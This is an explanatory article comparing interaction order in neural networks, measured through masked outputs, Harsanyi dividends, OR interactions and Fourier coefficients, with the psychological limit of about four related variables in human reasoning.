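# Interaction order and relational arity in neural networks: how they are measured and how they compare with human limits

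## What interaction order and relational arity mean

Interaction order and relational arity both count how many things matter together. The interaction order of a function, such as a trained neural network, is the number of elements in a joint effect that can't be reproduced by summing the effects of smaller groups. Relational arity is the number of argument slots that must be filled before a relation, such as "between", can hold or fail. Researchers use interaction order to describe what a network has learned, and psychologists use relational arity to describe how demanding a thought is for a person. Both counts bear on whether networks routinely combine more elements at once than people can. *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, by Halford, Wilson and Phillips, puts the human limit at about four variables.

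### A joint effect of two words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as a running example. A language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative should count it as positive. "Never" and "fails" each lean negative alone, but together they mean something close to "always succeeds". Methods that score each word separately miss this and wrongly assign some positive sentiment to both words.

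The joint effect shows up when one removes words and watches the model's score. Let S be the set of words that stay. The masked output, v(S), is the score the model gives when it receives the words in S with a baseline in place of all the others. The baseline is a stand-in value: in text usually a special mask token, in images often the average value of the pixel. The score here is the logit of the "positive" class, a raw number that the model later converts into a probability. Six words allow 2⁶ = 64 masked versions of the sentence. (Notation varies. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, also write S for the words that stay, while Kang and colleagues write S for the words they remove.)

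Only four of the 64 versions are needed to measure the interaction between "never" and "fails". Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative. The values below are invented to fit that finding, and a blank marks each masked word.

| Kept from the pair | What the model receives | v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both | Her acting never fails to impress | 3 |
| "fails" only | Her acting ___ fails to impress | −2 |
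| "never" only | Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
| neither | Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 1 |

With "fails" present, adding "never" moves the score from −2 to 3, a gain of 5. With "fails" absent, adding "never" moves it from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. The joint effect is the difference between those two contributions:

[3 − (−2)] − [(−1) − 1] = 5 + 2 = 7

The result is 7 whichever of the two words one starts with. It is also the difference between the actual score and the score predicted by adding the words' separate effects. Starting from 1, "never" alone lowers the score by 2 and "fails" alone lowers it by 3, so a model that only added these effects would give −4. The actual score is 3, which is 7 higher. The effect is called non-additive because this difference can't be attributed to either word alone.

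A joint effect above zero, like this one, is a synergy, meaning that the two words' combined effect on the score is greater than the sum of their separate effects. A joint effect below zero is a redundancy. Kang and colleagues found both in a model that described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the patches showing the ball were synergistic, while different parts of the dog were redundant with one another, since the legs add less when the input already includes the head.

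The 7 also depends on the other four words, which were visible in every row of the table. Masking "impress" as well might have given a different number. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore compute the four-value difference in many contexts and average it over all contexts with the same number of other inputs present. They call the number of other inputs the "order" of the interaction. This differs from interaction order, because the effect still concerns two inputs however many others are present, so "context size" is a safer name.

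### From pairs to larger groups

A three-way effect is the change in the joint effect of two elements when a third is added. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, give the example of a face detector that responds to eyes, nose and mouth. Suppose the detector adds one point to its score only when all three patches are visible. The joint effect of eyes and nose is then 0 when the mouth is hidden and 1 when it is visible, so the three-way effect is 1. No single patch or pair has any effect by itself.

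An effect of order k is what k elements contribute together, minus everything that smaller groups among them contribute. The Harsanyi dividend is one standard way to do this subtraction. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, puts the same idea as a test. If a function has no n-variable interaction among n variables, their contribution is a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. One of Friedman's simulated functions has eight inputs, of which one acts alone, four act in two pairs, and three are multiplied together. The highest order is therefore three, even though all eight inputs affect the output.

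Order is also different from correlation, as *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) stresses. Two words may appear together in nearly every review and still contribute separately to the score. Other words rarely appear together but have a strong joint effect when they do.

Kang and colleagues found an interaction of order four when they gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem, the ethical puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley. In their version the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. The leading effect behind the error combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". In a later account, *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report that swapping "trolley" for "tram" or "streetcar" changed little,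 whereas replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. That is good evidence that the words matter as a group, but it doesn't quite fit a pure all-or-nothing effect like the face detector's, which would have vanished if any one word were replaced. Either "tram" is close enough in meaning to have the same effect, or the four words are partly redundant.

Checking every group of words quickly becomes impractical as the text and the groups get larger. Six words form 15 pairs and 20 triples, but a hundred words form about 75 million groups of five.

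### Slots in a relation

Arity, the number of places in a relation, is an older idea from logic and the philosophy of relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a property as "one-place", because things have it one by one, and a relation as having two or more places. "Taller than" has two, as in "Ann is taller than Ben", and "between" has three, as in "Lyon is between Paris and Marseille". Without Marseille, one place is empty and what remains is neither true nor false. The places also have roles, so exchanging Ann and Ben changes what the sentence claims.

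In *Measuring relational complexity in oddity discrimination tasks*, Phillips (1997) uses "relational arity" for the number of related arguments and gives an example of relations being combined. From "Ann is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Cal", a person can work out that Ann is taller than Cal. On this theory, doing so means merging two two-argument relations into one three-argument ordering. Halford and colleagues use the same count to measure a task's relational complexity, which is the number of variables a person must relate in a single step once the task has been broken down as far as possible.

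### How the two counts come apart

Interaction order describes how an output depends on inputs, so it is defined only for a given function, set of inputs and baseline. Relational arity is the number of slots in a relation, which doesn't depend on any of these. For example, "between" has three slots whether or not a person or network is processing it.

A relation with many slots may need only small steps to check. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), a benchmark for language models, includes a task where the model must decide whether up to fifty molecules all share one chemical formula. With fifty molecules, the relation has fifty slots, but a solver can go down the list comparing the shared formula so far with the next molecule, so the benchmark gives the task a relational complexity of two. The interaction order of the answer can still be fifty. Suppose the original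 molecules all share a formula, and the baseline replaces each masked molecule with one that has a different formula from all the others. The answer is then "yes" only when all fifty originals are in place, which is a single joint effect of order fifty.

Relational arity can also be higher than interaction order. In one of the benchmark's number puzzles, which has a rated relational complexity of four, each entry is the sum of the same four earlier entries. Because a sum is additive, the missing number contains only order-one effects as a function of those four entries.

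How far a task can be broken into simpler steps is debatable. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* treats a third kind of problem, naming the molecules missing from a family that shares a formula, as impossible to reduce to two-slot steps. One might object that a program could generate the family one molecule at a time and look each one up in the list. For three models from late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2, all since superseded), completion was 39.7% lower on this task than on the shared-formula task. Arity can't explain the whole drop, because the missing-molecule task also requires a list averaging 29 entries, while the shared-formula task requires only a yes or no.

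### Inside a transformer

The elements of a joint effect can be inputs or parts of the network, which for language models is nearly always a transformer. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. An effect that depends on the whole word could therefore have order one if we count words and order four if we count tokens.

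For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head matches the second "Aunt" to the first and retrieves the word that followed it, "Sally". Heads and MLPs add their results to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so a later layer can use the results of any earlier one. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and converts these into probabilities for the next token.

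Heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all components. A circuit is the set of components and connections causally responsible for one particular behaviour, according to the definition reviewed in *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). Researchers look for circuits by interfering with the network. One crude method is ablation, in which they replace a component's output with zero or an average value and measure how the score changes. Seth and colleagues warn that switching the replacement can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

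Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which disturbs everything a component does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of some component. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces that component's output with the saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, so a change in the answer points to components that deal with which landmark it is.

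The same four-value calculation applies to components. Let v(S) be the score when only the components in S work normally. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, the four values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, a synergy. If either component is enough, the values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, a redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda show how testing one component at a time can mislead in these cases. When both are needed, restoring only one in a disrupted network does not restore the behaviour. When either is enough, knocking out one changes nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that neither matters. Transformers contain something like this redundancy in "backup" heads, which take over when another head fails. In one study, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

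### What is at stake for human understanding

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it and recompute every step. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that nobody they know feels they understand how such a network works. They attribute this mainly to how long an explanation would have to be. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but unbeatable Go would take more rules than anyone could count, and even the late ones would still add useful information.

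Interaction order would be a separate obstacle from the length of a network's description. A short description might be impossible to follow because each item in it joined nine elements at once, while a very long one might contain only simple pairs. Friedman notes that functions built from small groups of variables are generally easier to comprehend, but that forcing a function into that form can mislead when larger joint effects are present. Whether networks depend on joint effects of many elements is an empirical question. If they do, people may be unable to follow what the networks have learned even when every number is visible.

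A network would be evidence that they do if, on ordinary inputs, its masked outputs could not be reproduced from effects of order four or less. This would have to remain true when the baseline, the units (words or tokens, pixels or patches) or the scale of the output is changed. The evidence would be stronger if inspecting the components showed that the network combines those elements in one step, because a chain of small steps can also produce an effect of very high order, as in the example of the fifty molecules.

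The best evidence for the other side would be a description built only from small joint effects that predicts the network's score on masked inputs it was not fitted to. Large effects would also support that side if they were chains of small steps, which a person could follow one at a time, or if people perceived them as a single thing. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball in an image with a large one. The large ball covers many more pixels, so a network that checks them all for the same colour has an effect of far higher order, but a person finds the two balls about equally easy to see.

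## How many jointly acting variables people can handle

People can take in a large ball at a glance because the limit of about four variables doesn't apply to vision. Halford and colleagues treat vision as a specialised system with a much higher capacity. They apply the limit to deliberate thought, such as reasoning, planning and working out what a difficult sentence means. This kind of thought relies on working memory, which holds information while a person uses it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven "chunks", which are familiar units such as digits or whole words. Later experiments on recall and visual scanning lowered the estimate to between three and five.

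Relational complexity theory, which Halford and colleagues set out in 1998, holds that the number of variables a person must relate in one step matters more than the number of items. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but each is easy. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but it is very hard to follow because the reader must work out who saw, who met and who slept all together. (The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.)

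Later memory research also suggests that links are harder to remember than items. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. People made more errors on longer lists, mostly by confusing the right word with another from the same list, so they still knew which words were on it.

### Why each extra slot costs more

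Halford and colleagues explain the limit with a model of how a network of neurons might store a relation. Suppose the network has to store the facts that John loves Mary and Tom loves Wendy. It has to store the combinations, because a record of who fills each role would show that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved, but not who loves whom.

The model represents "loves", "John" and "Mary" each as a list of n numbers. It multiplies every combination of one number from each list and stores the products in a three-dimensional grid of n³ cells, called a tensor product. "Tom loves Wendy" gives another grid of the same size, which the model adds to the first cell by cell, so storing more facts takes no more cells. Each additional argument adds a dimension to the grid. Because the relation's name also takes up a dimension, the grid needs n^(a+1) cells, where a is the number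 of arguments. With lists of 16 numbers, that is 4,096 cells for two arguments, 65,536 for three, 1,048,576 for four and almost 17 million for five.

This predicts a soft limit. In one simulation, Halford and colleagues deleted 93.75% of the cells from a four-argument grid, leaving only as many as a three-argument grid has. The model could still distinguish stored facts from other combinations.

Exponential growth explains why each added argument should require more cells than the last, but not why people stop at four instead of three or six. That limit would depend on how many cells the brain can spare. A different model, by Shastri and Ajjanagadde, does give a number. In it, the neurons for a role fire in step with the neurons for whatever fills that role, and out of step with the rest. About five separate groups fit into one cycle, which is enough for the relation's name and four arguments.

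### Chunks, steps and what they lose

People clearly understand things that involve more than four variables. According to the theory, they do so by chunking or by segmentation.

Chunking turns several variables into one. Speed, distance and time are three related variables, but a driver can read speed off a dial as a single value. The driver can then use that value to think about acceleration, and chunk acceleration to think about force. While using a chunk, a person temporarily loses access to the relations inside it. To work out what happens to speed when the same journey takes half the time, the driver has to consider all three variables again. Chunks also take practice to form, so they help little with unfamiliar material. The joint effect of "never" and "fails" in the film review is easy for an English speaker to grasp partly because "never fails" is already a familiar phrase.

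Segmentation means taking a problem in steps. To check whether 4/8 equals 12/24, one can work out that each side is 0.5 and compare the results, without ever relating all four numbers at once. But someone has to devise the steps, and that can require an understanding of the whole structure. Halford and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Replying to critics in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, they point out that the puzzle is equivalent to x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, which is much easier. People have already learned the steps for solving an equation, whereas they have to invent steps for the puzzle. (Tomorrow is Wednesday.)

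Someone who can neither chunk nor segment a problem may fall back on a simpler version of it. Halford and colleagues compare this to analysing a three-factor experiment only two factors at a time. Most of the conclusions would be right, but the analysis would miss any three-way effect. A person could make the same mistake about a neural network and have little reason to notice, since the simplified account would usually work.

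### The bar-graph experiment

To measure the limit, researchers need a task that people can't easily chunk or segment. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the others. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data.

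In each problem, participants saw bar graphs of made-up data on an everyday topic and had to correctly complete a description of the data. In a problem about cakes, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. A third variable, such as icing, could change how much stronger the preference is, and a fourth could change the effect of the icing.

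Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction required 8 bars, a four-way interaction 16 and a five-way interaction 32. Because more bars might make a problem harder regardless of the order of the interaction, the researchers compared each three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which also required 8 bars, and each four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. They also kept the amount of text as similar as they could.

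Participants were significantly less accurate and slower on four-way than on three-way interactions. They did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell as the problems became more complex, according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), an account of the study for the public. After the four- and five-way problems, participants said things like "I kept losing information".

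The matched comparisons are good evidence that the amount of material didn't fully explain the difficulty. Language may still have contributed, because describing a higher-order interaction requires more nested comparisons. The experiment also tested people under timed conditions, so it doesn't show that nobody could work out a five-way interaction with written notes and a few hours.

The limit of "four variables" has been counted in two ways. In the 1998 theory, the outcome counts as a variable. If money, the importance of the occasion and hunger interact in someone's choice of restaurant, that is a three-way interaction but a relation between four variables. Halford's group used this count in an earlier survey, in which they asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way,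 and the researchers took the most common answer as support for a limit of four variables. In 2005, however, they counted a four-way interaction as four variables. Halford described it as "a four-dimensional task" in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The human limit is therefore an interaction order of three on the older count and four on the newer one, so using four in a comparison with networks favours people.

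Changing the type of graph may not help much. *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types* (2020) found that interactions were hard to see in every type of graph it tested, although people were reasonably good at recognizing when there was no effect. The study covered data graphs. An explanation of a neural network could instead name the words that act together, but a reader who learns that "trolley", "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" jointly cause an error still can't predict what the model will do when one of them changes.

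### Objections to the theory

The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone objected that chunking and segmentation could explain away any awkward result. If people succeed at a task with six variables, researchers can always say that they chunked some of them. Halford and colleagues replied that their rules don't allow researchers to assume people took interacting variables separately, because such variables must be interpreted together. They also required independent evidence of how people do the task, and said they had predicted some effects of complexity before anyone observed them, including in children's reasoning about balance scales.

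This answers much of the objection, but researchers still have to decide what to count. In *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, Phillips, Wilson and Halford (2009) acknowledge that the relational approach needs assumptions about its units. It assigns three variables both to inferring from two other comparisons that John is taller than Sue and to understanding that a shop has more fruit than apples. The variables are people in the first task and sets in the second, and Phillips and colleagues find it hard to see how the analysis of one task leads naturally to the analysis of the other.

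Pascual-Leone also disagreed about the number. He counts six dimensions in comparing 4/8 with 12/24, the four numbers and the two ratios, and holds that people can handle seven from the age of 15. Halford and colleagues reply that a person need not represent the ratios separately, and that he gives no evidence for a capacity of seven. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared Pascual-Leone's seven-unit model with Nelson Cowan's four-unit model in five experiments. In some of them, people saw the stimuli either briefly or for longer. Once the analysis allowed for a different number of acts of attention in each condition, the estimated capacity was the same in both. At least part of the disagreement may therefore be about what researchers are counting.

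Anderson, Lebiere and colleagues (1998) argued that a limit on attention could explain the same results. In ACT-R, their computer model of human thought, the items in a person's current goal share a fixed amount of activation equally. Two items get half each and four get a quarter each, which makes recall slower and less reliable. Halford and colleagues object that ACT-R measures complexity by counting symbols. They compare a set of problems such as x + 4 = 7 and x + 3 = 8, where both numbers vary, with a set such as x + 1 = 7 and x + 1 = 8, where only one does. Every equation has five symbols, but the second set seems easier. This objection relies on intuition, and Anderson and colleagues count items in the goal, not symbols. They also accept that a limit of four is broadly compatible with the goals in published ACT-R models, so the two groups disagree more about the cause of the limit than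 about its size.

Brain imaging doesn't settle the cause either, because both theories would predict more effort on harder problems. *Complexity in relational processing predicts changes in functional brain network dynamics* (Cocchi, Halford and colleagues, 2014) found that as the number of related variables rose, people did worse at a deductive reasoning task and activity increased in two brain networks involved in control.

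### Why order alone is not difficulty

People who can handle only four variables per step can still follow some effects of higher order, if they can consider the variables one at a time. For example, if a plane may take off only when it passes all ten checks on a pilot's checklist, the order is ten. The pilot can easily go through the checks one by one, because any failed check rules out takeoff, whatever the other nine show.

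Now suppose that four switches control one hall lamp, and flipping any of them changes whether the lamp is on. The order is only four, but whether moving a switch up turns the lamp on depends on the positions of the other three. Knowing the positions of only three switches doesn't help someone tell whether the lamp is on. A person therefore can't evaluate one switch and then set it aside, as the pilot does with each check.

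Someone who knows how the lamp works can still figure out whether it is on in steps, by counting the switches that are up and checking whether the number is odd or even. But the person has to discover this method first, and it works only because each switch exactly reverses the effect of the others. Counting wouldn't help with a bar-graph problem, where one variable might halve a difference and another might change the size of that reduction.

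Halford and colleagues have a test for whether a relation can be split up. For example, the facts might be that John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact has three slots, but the facts can be split into two lists, one of who played what and one of where each sport was played. Joining the lists by sport restores exactly the original facts, so the relational complexity is two. If we add the fact that Mark played soccer at the school, the same procedure also produces "John played soccer at the school", which isn't one of the facts, and splitting the facts in other ways fails too. The complexity is then three, although each fact still has three slots.

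The psychologists Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle objected that putting eight items in order would require a relation with eight slots. Halford and colleagues replied with the same reasoning, showing how to build the order by placing one item at a time, with no step relating more than three items.

Tasks with the same number of elements can also differ in difficulty. *Relational Integration and Attentional Control Are Crucial to Fluid Intelligence Together* (2026) describes a task in which people check whether three numbers are all the same, in ascending order or all different. Each answer depends on all three numbers, but the theory assigns these rules complexities of one, two and three, respectively. Accuracy falls as complexity rises, as the theory predicts.

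Research on how people learn categories gives similar results. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, used eight items that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size. People had to learn which four belonged to a category. A category based on one feature was the easiest. In the hardest, changing any one feature of an item always changed whether it belonged, and people more or less had to memorise each item. A category whose members had at least two of three given features was easier than the hardest one, even though both have an interaction order of three.

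*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that the difficulty of a category depends on the length of the shortest formula that defines it using "and", "or" and "not". A category that requires three features takes three terms, while the three-switch pattern takes ten. The ten-item checklist takes ten terms and the four-switch lamp takes sixteen, so the lamp is more complex despite its lower order. Feldman was explaining how hard categories are to learn from examples, which isn't quite the same as how hard a rule is to follow once it has been explained.

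In *An Algebra of Human Concept Learning* (2006), Feldman instead broke categories down into the simplest rules that together define them and counted the features in each rule. This count comes closer to capturing the difference between the checklist and the lamp. The checklist breaks down into ten rules that each involve one item, such as "the fuel check must pass", while the lamp breaks down into eight rules that each involve all four switches.

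## Splitting a model's output into joint effects of each order

A single "and" effect, which appears only when every member of a group is present, is enough to describe the pilot's checklist. Describing the same checklist with odd-or-even patterns like the hall lamp's takes 1,024 terms. Describing the lamp takes either one odd-or-even pattern and a constant, or fifteen "and" effects.

A neural network with n inputs has 2ⁿ masked outputs v(S), one for each set S of inputs left unmasked. Researchers can split these outputs into joint effects using different kinds of terms. A complete set of such terms is a basis. Common choices are Harsanyi dividends (AND terms), OR interactions, and Fourier coefficients (parity, or odd-or-even, terms). Each reproduces every masked output exactly, but the importance they assign to each order can differ.

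### Harsanyi dividends

The dividend comes from bargaining theory. Dehez (2017), in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, traces it to 1959, when the economist John Harsanyi assigned a dividend to every coalition (any subset of a group) for its members to share. A coalition's dividend is what it earns minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In Harsanyi's 1963 bargaining model, the members of each coalition negotiate over its dividends.

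Suppose Ann earns 1 alone, 3 with Ben, 1 with Cal, and 6 with both. Groups without Ann earn nothing. Ann's own dividend is 1, the dividend of Ann and Ben is 3 − 1 = 2, and the dividend of all three is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. If each group splits its dividend equally among its members, Ann gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, Ben gets 1 + 1 = 2, and Cal gets 1. These amounts are their Shapley values, which score individuals, so they don't show which groups earned the money.

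For a network, inputs take the place of people and masked outputs take the place of earnings. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, describe each dividend as an AND relationship like the face detector's, in which masking any one member removes the whole effect. The output for S is therefore the sum of the dividends of every group that is still complete:

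v(S) = Σ D(T), over every T inside S

"Inside" includes S itself and the empty set, whose dividend is the output for a fully masked input. The reverse formula gives each dividend in terms of the outputs, where |S| is the number of members of S:

D(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), over every T inside S

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) works out the dividend for two inputs. It is the same four-value calculation that gave 7 for "never" and "fails", except that all the other inputs are masked. In that example the other four words of the review were visible, so the 7 was the sum of the dividends of every group containing both words.

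The two formulas agree because the signs alternate, as *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) shows in a short proof. If we add up the dividends inside S, each smaller output v(A) appears once for every set between A and S. Half of these appearances have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel and only v(S) remains. For example, the sets between {a} and {a, b, c} are {a}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, with signs +, −, − and +.

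Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, computed the dividends of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" for BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it on film reviews. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative dividend, but the pair had a strongly positive one. All the dividends summed to 0.98, and those of groups without "never" summed to −0.96, so the groups containing "never" contributed 1.94.

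An exact match doesn't show that a network works this way. There are as many dividends as masked outputs, and *shapiq* (2024), which describes a software library for computing interactions, notes that every possible function has exactly one set of dividends. Even a table of random numbers would have one. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, accept that the decomposition could be "just a mathematical transformation". For better evidence, they test whether a few dividends are enough and whether the same ones recur across inputs and networks.

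### OR interactions

Sometimes either of two words is enough to produce the same effect. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". If either adjective alone lowers the score by 2, and both together also lower it by 2, the dividends are −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 only corrects for counting the same complaint twice, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the combination sounds positive. An OR interaction describes this case with a single effect of −2, which appears when at least one of the words is present.

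Write O(T) for the OR interaction of T and N for the full set of inputs. The formulas are:

v(S) = O(∅) + Σ O(T), over every T that shares at least one member with S

O(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(N without L), over every L inside T

The second formula is for nonempty T, and O(∅) is the output for the fully masked input. OR interactions are computed by masking parts of the full input, whereas dividends are computed by restoring parts of the fully masked input. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. Swapping "kept" and "masked" throughout gives a new function, which *shapiq* calls the conjugate game. Its dividends are the original function's OR interactions with their signs reversed. OR interactions therefore reproduce all 2ⁿ outputs for the same reason that dividends do, and Li and Zhang prove that no other set of OR effects would.

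For a single word, the OR interaction is how much the score drops when that word is removed from the full sentence. For a pair, it is the negative of the pair's joint effect when all the other words are visible. "Never" and "fails" therefore had an OR interaction of −7.

### Fourier coefficients

A parity pattern for a group T is +1 when an even number of T's members are present and −1 when an odd number are. The Fourier coefficient F(T) is the weight of that pattern, and its degree is the number of inputs in T. Butler and colleagues give the formulas, in which |S∩T| is the number of T's members that are present in S:

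F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| v(S), over every S

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T), over every T

F(T) is half the difference between the average output when an even number of T's members are present and the average when an odd number are. For the empty set, F(T) is the average output. An input that tends to raise the score has a negative coefficient because its pattern is −1 when the input is present.

These formulas reproduce every output because any two different parity patterns are orthogonal, meaning that they agree on exactly half of the masked inputs and disagree on the rest. One pattern therefore doesn't affect the measured weight of another.

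### One function described three ways

Ann, Ben and Cal's earnings follow the formula v = a + 2ab + 3abc, where a, b and c are each 1 if the person with that initial is present and 0 if not. The same formula could describe a network with three inputs. The table gives the outputs and all three sets of coefficients.

| Set | Output | Dividend | OR interaction | Fourier coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
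| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 6 | −1.375 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 5 | −0.875 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.375 |
| a, b | 3 | 2 | −5 | 0.875 |
| a, c | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.375 |
| b, c | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.375 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 3 | 3 | −0.375 |

The formula gives the dividends directly. The three-way dividend is 3, half of the full output of 6. The OR interactions also add up to 6, but their split across orders is very different. Single inputs contribute 14, because removing a from the full input lowers the output by 6, removing b lowers it by 5 and removing c lowers it by 3. Pairs contribute −11 and the three-way term contributes 3.

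In the Fourier basis, the square of each coefficient other than the constant is its pattern's contribution to the variance of the output across the eight masked versions. The squares add up to about 3.98, of which degree one accounts for 70%, degree two for 26% and degree three for 3.5%.

One three-way effect can be half of the output but 3.5% of the variance because the two measures use different inputs. The dividends describe how the output builds up from the fully masked input to the full input, where the three-way effect adds 3. The variance gives equal weight to all eight masked versions, and the three-way effect is active in only one of them.

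The Fourier basis also divides that effect among other orders. Written in parity patterns, 3abc becomes eight terms of size 3/8, and only one of them has degree three. The dividend of c alone is 0 because c does nothing unless a and b are both present. But adding c raises the output by 3 in one of the four combinations of a and b, an average of 0.75, and this average appears at degree one.

Katar (2026), in *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, proves more generally that multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the joint effect of T averaged over every combination of the other inputs. For a and b, this gives 4 × 0.875 = 3.5, which is the average of their joint effect without c (2) and with c (5).

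Geneticists also use both descriptions. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) compares two ways of measuring how mutations act together. Biochemists usually measure the joint effect relative to one natural protein, which corresponds to using dividends. The alternative is to average the effect over all possible combinations of the other mutations, which corresponds to using Fourier coefficients. Both keep all the information, and coding the two states of each position as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 converts the first into the second.

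Poelwijk and colleagues suggest that the averages may be more informative about a biological system. With a network, people often want to explain one particular input, which is a reason to prefer a fixed starting point. But dividends start from a fully masked input, which is much less natural than the biochemists' protein. OR interactions start from the unmasked input, which is a closer equivalent to that protein.

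### What happens when one leaves out the high orders

Researchers often judge a simplified description by its faithfulness, R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the description's total squared error to the total squared deviation of the outputs from their average. An R² of 100% means the description reproduces every masked output.

Leaving out the three-way dividend in the example gives a + 2ab. This is correct for seven of the eight versions but off by 3 for the full input, so R² is 72%. Leaving out the three-way Fourier term instead gives an error of 0.375 in all eight versions, and R² is 96.5%. Its squared error is the smallest possible with only single and pairwise effects.

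One can also write that better description in AND terms:

0.375 + 0.25a − 0.75b − 0.75c + 3.5ab + 1.5ac + 1.5bc

It still has no three-way term, so AND terms of order one and two can also achieve 96.5% if one refits their sizes after dropping the dividend. Refitting also changes the apparent effects of the inputs. The refitted terms give b an effect of −0.75 on its own, even though b alone leaves the true output at 0.

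A high R² can hide a high-order effect that matters a great deal for a particular input. Suppose that each of ten words adds 0.3 to a score and that a bonus of 3 appears when all ten are present, so the bonus is half of the full score of 6. The best description using effects of order four or less still has an R² of about 98%, because the bonus appears in only one of the 1,024 masked versions. But it gives about 4.1 instead of 6 for the full sentence. Someone testing whether a network needs effects of more than four inputs should therefore check the error on the full input separately.

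### Simple rules that look complicated in another basis

Some rules need only one term in one basis but more than a thousand in another. This table shows how many nonzero terms, not counting the constant, each basis needs for three rules about n inputs. The output is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Dividends | OR interactions | Fourier coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND: all are present | 1 | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2ⁿ − 1 |
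| OR: at least one is present | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| XOR: an odd number are present | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1 |

AND has 2ⁿ Fourier terms, counting the constant, and Katar's calculation shows that each has size 1/2ⁿ. For the ten-item checklist, only one term has degree ten, and it accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. The 252 terms of degree five account for about a quarter. Someone who saw only the variance by degree would have little reason to suspect a single ten-way effect.

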